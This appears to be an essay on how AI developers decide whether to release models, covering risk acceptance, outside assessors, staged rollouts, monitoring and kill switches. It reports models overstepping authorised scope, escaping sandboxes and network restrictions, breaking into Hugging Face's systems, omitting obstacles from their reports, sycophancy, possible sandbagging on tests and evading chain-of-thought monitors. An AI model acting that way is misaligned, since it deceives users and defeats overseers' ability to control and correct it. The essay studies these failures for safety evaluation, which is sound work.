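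OpenAI also writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make that justification invalid. Its acceptance can therefore lapse, much as Microsoft's security exceptions expire. For example, if further training greatly improved a model's capabilities, OpenAI would have to reassess the model and update its report. Even without such a change, OpenAI considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

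California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) mainly requires disclosure. Large developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than OpenAI's definition of severe harm. It doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk or require the state's approval for a release.

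A developer that breaks its published framework can face penalties under SB 53, which gives it a reason to promise less in that document. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's governance framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework, noting that the newer document lacks the commitment to halt development of Critical models and largely leaves out models used only inside the company. It also objects that OpenAI now says only that it "may" seek outside expertise, though even the Preparedness Framework promises outside testing only where OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible.

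When it published the governance framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and goes beyond the law. OpenAI may intend to keep all its promises, but the law gives outsiders more power to enforce some of them than others.

### Who may accept a risk for other people?

All these rules leave the final decision to somebody's judgement, because no formula reliably combines the evidence. For example, a model may score just below a threshold but show signs of detecting that it is being tested, or experts may fail to break a safeguard in a week but report that they were getting close. OpenAI therefore bases its findings about capability on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and Anthropic came to consider fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

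People can also favour their own interests when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose a company expects to earn $2 billion from a model that has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, nearly all of it to other people. The expected damage is $5 billion. If the company is worth $100 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. Releasing the model would benefit its shareholders, but society as a whole would lose unless users gained more than $3 billion from it.

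Nobody knows whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%. At 0.01% the expected damage is only $50 million, and the same release looks sensible. The decision therefore requires judgement, but a company that wants to release the model can favour the lower figure without saying anything that can be proved false.

Software companies also accepted risks on behalf of other people. A worm that spread through a flaw in Windows could disrupt people who had never bought it. But a customer who distrusted a new version of Windows could often wait for the first service pack, while someone harmed by a weapon that an AI model helped to build would have had no say. The worst outcomes of releasing a model are also much larger, and a later patch can't reverse them.

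One response is to give power over releases to people who don't profit from them. OpenAI's board committee and Anthropic's Trust serve this purpose, and Kolter's testimony is evidence that such a body can delay a model. But the body still depends on the company for information. Not For Private Gain notes that the public doesn't know whether OpenAI told the committee about earlier containment failures before the Hugging Face incident.

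Employees can provide another check, because they may know about problems that never reach the board. Anthropic shares its final, unredacted Risk Reports with most of its staff, has a channel for anonymous complaints, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns. OpenAI lets employees request summaries of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, within limits. These measures work only if employees are willing to speak up, and many own shares in their company, which may discourage them.

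Companies can also let independent experts examine the evidence. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, the organisations may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk with the researchers responsible. OpenAI said the agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

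Apollo's assignment resembles a review of a safety case. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims about subversion, in which a model secretly works against its developers. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that no model has attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The fourth claim supports the third, because a clean record in internal use would be much weaker evidence if OpenAI couldn't detect such reasoning.

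Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

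Critics say this is much less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he spoke of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' tasks are very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can tell assessors what the assessors have overlooked. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

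Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. thezvi welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise.

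Better access for assessors would make it harder for a company to overlook or understate a risk, but it would not settle whether the company should be the one to accept that risk. Even if assessors report that a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, OpenAI's leadership still decides whether that is too high, and it can accept a risk that the people exposed to it would refuse.

Anthropic concedes much of this in its own policy. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough, possibly under national regulation. In the shorter term, it suggests auditors or standards bodies could review the arguments voluntarily. It also warns that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such outside review, so a regulator given the task today would have to develop its methods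 while making decisions.

For now, a government is more likely to judge a company's decision afterwards. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A court can penalise a company for taking an unacceptable risk, and the prospect of a penalty may make other developers more careful, but a court can't undo a catastrophe.

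## What did developers decide at actual launches?

Developers rarely explain a release decision in enough detail for outsiders to follow it. Four decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic are partial exceptions. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with faults it had disclosed. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month after rating its risk as low.

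### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI had offered GPT-4o in ChatGPT for almost a year when it released an update that made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI is unusually frank about how the update passed review.

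The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

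Experienced staff had also talked to the model in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but hadn't told these testers to look for it, and none of the tests required for release measured it.

The company therefore had to decide whether good measurements outweighed a few people's unease. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call". It used "we" throughout its account and did not identify who made the decision.

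The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A larger user trial would have measured people's preference for the update more precisely, but it would not have shown OpenAI whether they preferred it because it flattered them. Suppose 54% of trial users preferred the new version. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way. With 100,000 it would be 0.3, which would leave no doubt that people preferred the update. OpenAI also used thumbs-up data both as a reward in training and as one of its measures in A/B tests.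 A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not it has improved.

OpenAI's account doesn't include how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If they felt uneasy at most launches, their unease was weak evidence of a problem. It would have been better to find out what was bothering them and write a test for it before deciding than to simply trust them.

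OpenAI changed its launch approval in roughly this direction, promising to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to decide launches. It also committed to blocking launches based on approximate measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good, and began adding sycophancy tests to the release process. It promised to publish the known limitations of every update, even small ones, but set no threshold for any of these promises.

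### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

Seventeen months later, OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for the kind of behaviour it had promised to treat as a reason to block a launch. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

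In an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, summarised in Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, Jain said the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. But it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, went ahead with work without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe.

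The model had improved on what OpenAI calls "laziness", or giving up too easily when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. The two are hard to separate. Suppose an agent meets an obstacle, such as a missing password, in 1,000 tasks. In 800 tasks it has a permitted way round the obstacle, and in the other 200 it should stop and ask.

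| | Gives up needlessly (of 800) | Oversteps its authority (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 160 | 4 |
| Persistent model | 40 | 20 |

The persistent model finishes 120 more tasks and takes 16 more unauthorised actions. It is the better model only if one unauthorised action does less harm than 7.5 abandoned tasks. That may be true for an agent that sorts holiday photographs, but it is very unlikely to be true for one that handles a bank's payments. A developer releasing a single model for both uses has to choose one balance between finishing tasks and avoiding unauthorised actions, or let customers adjust it.

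OpenAI does not appear to have published a numerical bar. Jain called the company's standard "extremely high", and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had described strengthened alignment "thresholds" and "higher bars" for training, but neither gave figures. The clearest criterion that can be drawn from the interview is that the new model was worse than GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI did publish a figure on whether GPT-6 Astra stays within scope. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company built a test based on the incident to see whether a model would overstep its limits when given a hard or impossible task. OpenAI reported that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

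UK AISI's own simulations produced the opposite ranking, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack (reaching a target by tampering with software it uses) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra continued even after being told that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

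GPT-6 Astra stayed in scope perfectly on one test but did considerably worse than the previous model on another, so "worse than GPT-6 Astra" is a less certain standard than it sounds.

OpenAI attributed the decision to the company as a whole and didn't say which people or committee made it. It gave up a launch planned for October and announced this the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models. Giving up the launch probably hurt OpenAI less than giving up a bigger one would have, since customers already had GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. A smaller model in the same series, GPT-6.1 Sol, did go on sale.

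The timing may also have mattered. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September, eight days before the announcement, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI said the incident involved a different model, but the company had already paused training of its most capable systems because of it. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have met the standard for release if the incident hadn't happened. OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

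### GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. It had new regressions, one of which again concerned how the model reports its work. The table compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra. The first three rows come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and the rest come from the system card's overview, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

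| Measure | Change from GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Multistep professional work (Agents' Last Exam) | 5.2 points higher, at less than a third of the cost |
| Scientific work (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 9 points higher, at less than a third of the cost |
| Long professional projects (GDPval v2) | 6.2 points higher, with 22% fewer output tokens |
| Most alignment evaluations | Similar |
| Leaving known obstacles out of its reports | More likely |
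| Signs of evaluation awareness | More |
| Evading monitors that read its chain of thought | Better at it in some tests |

OpenAI measured the gains to a tenth of a point, but the overview gives only the direction of the regressions. "More likely" could mean a rise from 1% to 1.1% or from 1% to 10%, and that difference matters to a reader deciding whether to rely on the model's reports.

An omission can do as much damage as a false statement. If a model tested a program on three systems and couldn't install it on a fourth, it can truthfully report that every test it ran succeeded. A user who reads this may ship the program to customers on the fourth system. Omissions are also harder to grade than false statements, because the grader has to know which obstacles the model met and decide which ones the user needed to hear about.

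Leaving out known obstacles matters more when a model does research. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released to outside customers after rating it High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. The system card describes ways such a model might later cause severe harm, including by giving researchers "misleading accounts of experiments". Omitting known obstacles is a mild version of that behaviour, and OpenAI found it becoming more common in Astra.

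OpenAI made its case for releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in its launch post and system card. In the post, it presented the model as better and cheaper, with token prices 20% below GPT-6 Astra's. In the system card, it reported similar results on most alignment tests, particularly those with agents, and said it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet". It expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and let fewer customers use versions that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. But it doesn't appear to have explained why this model's reporting was good enough when GPT-6.1 Astra's was not.

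There are several possible reasons. The regression may have been smaller this time, or OpenAI may consider omissions less serious than false claims about completed work. The main problem with GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been its unauthorised actions, with poor reporting as a secondary fault. Commercial pressure is another possible explanation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If OpenAI had published the rates for all three models, outsiders could have ruled out some of these explanations.

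Outside testers did not make the evidence much clearer. On biological risks, Sequitur Research found large improvements in the model's abilities, SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. OpenAI's own high-level tests showed a slight decline. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and did less than its best. The testers also set different tasks, which could explain the disagreement. In either case, OpenAI could not determine the level of risk from a score alone.

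### Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026

On 9 November Anthropic released one model under two names. As Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for it through a verification programme for either cybersecurity or the life sciences. According to Help Net Security, Claude Enterprise customers can also use Mythos without joining a programme, inside a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities.

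Anthropic tested whether the model would break out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. It weakened the sandbox and ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. The table shows how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox, and how Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment.

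| Model | Used something from outside the sandbox | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | Low (August 2026) |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | Low (September) |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | Low (September) |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | Low (November) |

The improvement since Mythos 5 is far too large to be chance, but the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could be. If the 1,800 scenarios were independent, the error bar on each figure would be about 0.8 percentage points. Even a rate of 3.1% means roughly 56 escapes in the 1,800 scenarios, though the test was designed to provoke them.

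The rate fell by a factor of more than 12 while the rating stayed the same, so the rate can't have determined the rating. Anthropic had recently made the rating worse, moving it from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had left the company less certain about how its models behave. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the new rating.

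The rating comes from an argument much like a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases it on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. A sandbox result bears mainly on the claim about known misalignment. Even a rate of zero would not justify a rating of low if the other claims were weak, though a rate well above 3.1% might be compatible with that rating if they were strong.

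This is a sensible way to reason about catastrophe, which no test can measure directly, but outsiders can't tell what result would have changed the decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi calls the ratings "a function of vibes", but thinks most of the resulting decisions are good and tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is low.

thezvi makes the same complaint about biology. In one exercise, teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biological problems, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model remained below its threshold for help with novel weapons. thezvi agrees, but asks what higher number would have crossed it.

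On a third risk, the automation of AI research, thezvi thinks Anthropic got the answer wrong. In September Anthropic had supported its assessment of Opus 5.5 by saying that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. Shortly before the Mythos 5.2 launch, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerns a newer internal model, though thezvi considers the two models reasonably close. The true factor could be above or below 2, so even with a number to compare against, Anthropic had to decide how to treat the uncertainty.

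During training, Anthropic deliberately held back some skills that could speed up AI development, keeping them at about the level of Opus 5.5, according to Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026). Anthropic therefore gave up some usefulness before the release decision.

The restrictions on Mythos keep a model with looser safeguards from people who might misuse it. They don't address any tendency to leave a sandbox, because everyone can use the same underlying model as Fable. Fable's filters redirect high-risk cybersecurity requests to an older model, which may prevent some escapes, but not those that occur during innocent work such as repairing a company's software. For that risk, the general release relied on the low rating and whatever monitoring and containment surrounded the model.

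### Where numbers decided and where judgement did

No published numerical threshold settled any of the four decisions. The closest case was GPT-4o, where OpenAI gave users' measured approval more weight than testers' doubts, and this was the decision it regretted. The trial measured approval correctly, so the case does not show that developers should generally trust people over numbers. OpenAI treated approval as a measure of quality and did not measure the failure that mattered.

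Tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse, and its developer judged the decline too large. For GPT-6.2 Astra and Mythos 5.2, the developers combined many results, some better and some worse than before, but did not publish how much weight they gave each one.

Developers traded criteria against each other in both directions. OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra's persistence because it came with unauthorised actions and poor reporting, then accepted less complete reports from GPT-6.2 Astra along with better performance at a lower price. Anthropic had to balance preventing misuse against avoiding needless refusals. It had admitted that Fable 5.1's filters would block some harmless requests "out of an abundance of caution". Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing, and Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust. If they are, Anthropic reduced false blocks without allowing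 more misuse, but the drop in blocks alone can't establish that, because a weaker filter would also block less.

The four disclosed cases are a selected sample, so they do not show that developers hold back one model in four. Both companies chose what to reveal, though OpenAI had little choice about explaining GPT-4o after users had seen the problem. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra also made OpenAI look careful at a time when it was under criticism. A developer leaves no public record when it quietly drops a weak candidate or releases a flawed one whose faults nobody notices. Other developers may decide quite differently.

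Outsiders can check only some of these four decisions against what happened next. The GPT-4o update was a false pass in the ordinary sense, though OpenAI had set no threshold for sycophancy. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been a false block, but the public never used it, so there is no record of public use to check the decision against. A developer that judges its release process only by the models it released will find the bad models it let through but miss the good ones it held back.

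## What remains to be decided after release?

Microsoft made product teams plan for security incidents before releasing software. The release chapter of its process guidance warned that any software could be released with unknown flaws, and that even a program with no known flaws could face new kinds of attack. Each team had to name the engineering group that would handle incidents. A team without such a group had to write an emergency plan with contacts for three to five engineers, three to five marketing staff and one or two managers. Someone had to be available at all times.

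The team also needed a way to issue a patch immediately, without waiting for the next service pack. It had to list the filename, version and source of every component from outside the project, because it might have to patch a flaw in code it hadn't written.

### Which reports lead to a patch

Microsoft decides which reported flaws to patch. For Windows, it intends to issue an update or guidance, usually on the second Tuesday of the month, if a flaw violates the purpose of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, it normally considers the flaw only for the next version of Windows. A security boundary separates code and data with different levels of trust, such as ordinary programs and the kernel, the core of the operating system.

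By default, Microsoft doesn't patch flaws in some protective features. Address space layout randomisation, for example, makes it hard for attackers to predict where a program keeps things in memory. An attacker who defeats it still needs another flaw or trick to break in, so defeating it isn't a direct risk.

An AI developer could ask similar questions about a reported failure. An agent crosses a boundary when it reads files without permission, but not when it writes a dull summary. But a single report shows only that the failure can happen, so the developer also has to find out how often it does, then choose a remedy that may affect much more than that failure.

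### Remedies for a model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes ways to limit a model after release, from banning individual users to shutting it down. The table compares the main remedies, including changes to the model itself. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

| Remedy | Speed | Main side effect | If the weights are public |
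|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Fast | Customers' products may stop working | Copies stay in use |
| Return to an earlier version | Fast | The earlier version's faults come back | Copies stay in use |
| Change the system prompt | Fast | Other behaviour may shift | Users can ignore the change |
| Add a filter | Fast if the filter already exists | It may block harmless requests | Users can remove it |
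| Restrict access | Fast | Legitimate users lose access too | Impossible |
| Retrain the model | Slow | Any behaviour may shift | Users can keep the old version |

Withdrawing a model is simplest soon after launch. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few other products depended on either when it was withdrawn. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model that many customers rely on, since a shutdown could break those customers' applications and, in some industries, cause deaths. They suggest arranging fallback systems in advance and exempting approved safety-critical customers from some restrictions.

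Returning to an earlier version changes many behaviours at once, but the developer already has a record of how that version behaved. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o. Going back doesn't help if the earlier version has the same fault.

Even a small change to the system prompt needs a fresh evaluation. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to shorten the replies of Claude Code, its programming tool, by adding a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100 words. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After users complained about quality, the company removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the line four days after adding it.

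An ordinary software bug also contributed to the complaints. Code meant to clear the model's old reasoning once after an idle period instead cleared it on every later turn. Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its engineers needed more than a week to find the cause before they could correct the code. The company has since promised to test each prompt change more broadly, and to use gradual rollouts and waiting periods for changes that might make the model less capable.

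Retraining needs the most testing because it can change any of the model's failure rates. A filter doesn't change the model, so the developer mainly has to measure what the filter catches and what it wrongly blocks.

If a model's weights are public, the developer can't apply any of these remedies to copies that other people hold. It can publish a better version and ask people to switch, but it can't make them.

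### Release in stages

A developer can limit the damage from a bad release by giving the model to a small group first. Software companies call this a canary test. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix randomly assigns some users to the new version and others to the old one, then compares how well films play for the two groups.

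Netflix's developers wanted to stop a bad version quickly, so they kept repeating statistical tests designed to be used only once, which raised the risk of a false alarm. Lindon and colleagues replaced these with sequential tests, which keep that risk below a set level however often developers check the results. One test took 11 seconds to detect a fault that stopped films from playing, and another took about 65 seconds to detect slower starts. The old method would have needed 30 minutes or more.

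The tests were fast partly because people start films constantly and the software records each start automatically. Rare events take longer to measure. If a model fails in 1 of 100,000 conversations, the developer will need 100,000 conversations on average to see one failure, and a grader still has to recognise it.

Suppose a developer wants an agent to delete a file without permission in no more than 1 of 100,000 conversations. The files have backups, so users can recover them. The agent has passed 30,000 tests without an unauthorized deletion, which rules out rates above about 1 in 10,000, but only for situations like those in the tests. The developer releases the agent in three stages and stops a stage if unauthorized deletions reach a limit. The table assumes that these deletions are independent and that the developer detects each one immediately.

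| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| Stop at failure number | 2 | 5 | 900 |
| Chance of completing the stage at a true rate of 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| At 1 in 10,000 | 74% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| At 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 2.9% | under 0.1% |
| At 1 in 500,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | over 99.9% |

If the agent really causes one deletion per 1,000 conversations, because people use it in ways the tests didn't cover, the developer will stop the release after two deletions, or about 2,000 conversations. If the developer had released the agent to everyone, at 100 million conversations a day, it would have caused 100,000 deletions on the first day. An agent that causes one deletion per 10,000 conversations usually gets through stage 1, but the developer stops it in stage 2 at the fifth deletion, after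 about 50,000 conversations.

Stage 2 is the first stage large enough to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. But even an agent at half the permitted rate would have a 56% chance of being stopped there, so the developer might plan a larger second stage with a higher limit.

The developer can watch these counts continuously without causing extra false alarms. A count of failures never falls, so the chance that it reaches the limit during a stage equals the chance that it is at or above the limit at the end. If the developer instead recalculated a confidence bound every hour and stopped the first time it looked bad, the problem Netflix had would return.

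Stage 3 is useful even after a good result in stage 2, because the new users may use the agent differently. Netflix avoids this difference by choosing its first users at random, but AI developers often choose customers they trust. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected cybersecurity customers first and planned to offer it to other paying customers later, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Trusted customers are less likely to misuse a model, so the first stage is safer, but its failure rate is a less reliable estimate of the rate in later stages.

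### When detection is slow or incomplete

Suppose the agent's failure rate was 1 in 500,000 among the early users but is 1 in 20,000 among the general public. In stage 3, the failure count reaches 900 after about 18 million conversations, or a little over four hours at 100 million a day. A 35-second delay in stopping then adds about 2 failures, a delay of two and a half hours adds about 520, and a four-day delay adds 20,000.

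There are real examples of all three delays. Anthropic's prompt change lasted four days. In September 2026, OpenAI took about two and a half hours to manually stop a research run after a model got round its internet restrictions, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a system that stops a research job within 35 seconds of receiving the instruction. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the company already had a way to take down its public models.

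Slow grading can make an early stage pointless. If 1,000 people each have ten conversations in a morning and the graders report that evening, stage 1 is over before anyone learns of the second deletion. At a rate of one deletion per 1,000 conversations, there would have been about ten by then. The limit protects people only if conversations arrive more slowly than grading results.

Missed failures also weaken the limit. If the monitor catches only a quarter of the deletions, the fifth one it reports is about the twentieth to happen. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would then complete stage 2 about 89% of the time instead of 2.9%. In effect, the developer has unintentionally raised its threshold to 1 in 25,000.

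A developer can estimate how much its monitor misses by checking a random sample of what the monitor let through. OpenAI sends 5% of the activity that passes its first screening for further review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Suppose a first screening catches 20 failures and reviewers find 3 more in a random 5% sample of the rest. They would estimate that the screening missed 60 failures and caught a quarter of the total. But with only three failures in the sample, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 175, and the share caught from 10% to 62%. The reviewers may also miss some failures in the sample.

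### Reviews before internal use

A model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were still in testing, and the September incident happened during training. A review held only before public release would have come too late both times. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared such cases to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers.

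OpenAI now has a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside customers. The company explained in November 2026 that it relies on different protections at each stage. During research it knows least about how a model will behave, so it depends on monitoring and on sandboxes with no live internet access. Employees who use the model for practical work give it more access, and the company then relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group and board committee "may" review these decisions, but it didn't commit them to doing so each time.

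The 2025 Preparedness Framework had already moved part of the safety check from release to development. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards while it develops a model with Critical capability, whatever it plans to do with the model.

Internal use can also serve as a first stage of release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for long periods. When it met a restriction, it often looked for a workaround, whereas earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI's usual pre-deployment tests had missed this, but a limited, monitored trial among staff revealed it. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions, because each step could look harmless alone. It then restored limited access.

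Before doing so, OpenAI replayed a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The test is better evidence about these kinds of failure than about new ones, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to these failures.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it also told its teams to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious security alert was false, which applies "hold unless shown safe" to individual alerts.

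The September incident tested these arrangements, and the decision to stop was the slow part. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. With Control Room, a job must be linked to an approved safety case and needs authorisation to keep producing output. If Control Room itself fails, every job stops. But it still depends on a person deciding to send the stop instruction or a monitoring system triggering it.

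### Does monitoring excuse weak testing?

A developer that can withdraw a model after release has less reason to test it thoroughly beforehand. It can launch sooner and let users find the failures, although few of them have agreed to be testers. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, a Substack post by Mowshowitz, praises OpenAI for pausing the long-running model and describing what went wrong, but argues that monitoring is no lasting answer to a model that will break its restrictions to finish a task. Learning from use can work if developers use each incident to find the underlying problem, but they are "sitting on a time bomb" if they only patch one symptom after another.

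The usual reply is that developers can measure some failure rates only in real use. Some failures are too rare to show up in tests, and test conversations won't match everything that millions of people ask. Ordinary software has this problem too. Lindon and colleagues say it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to maintain a test environment that fully matches real use.

This is a good reason to monitor a model, but it excuses a developer only for failures that testing could not have found. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. A developer that discovers such a rate after launch can't blame the limits of testing unless people are using the model in ways the developer could not have anticipated. OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o for sycophancy before release because it already knew of the risk. Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI estimates that its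 system adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors, Help Net Security reports.

The reply also doesn't answer Mowshowitz's objection, because measuring a failure rate in use doesn't show whether a repair has dealt with the cause. To check that, the developer could exclude from retraining some of the situations in which the model failed, then see whether the failure rate falls in those too.

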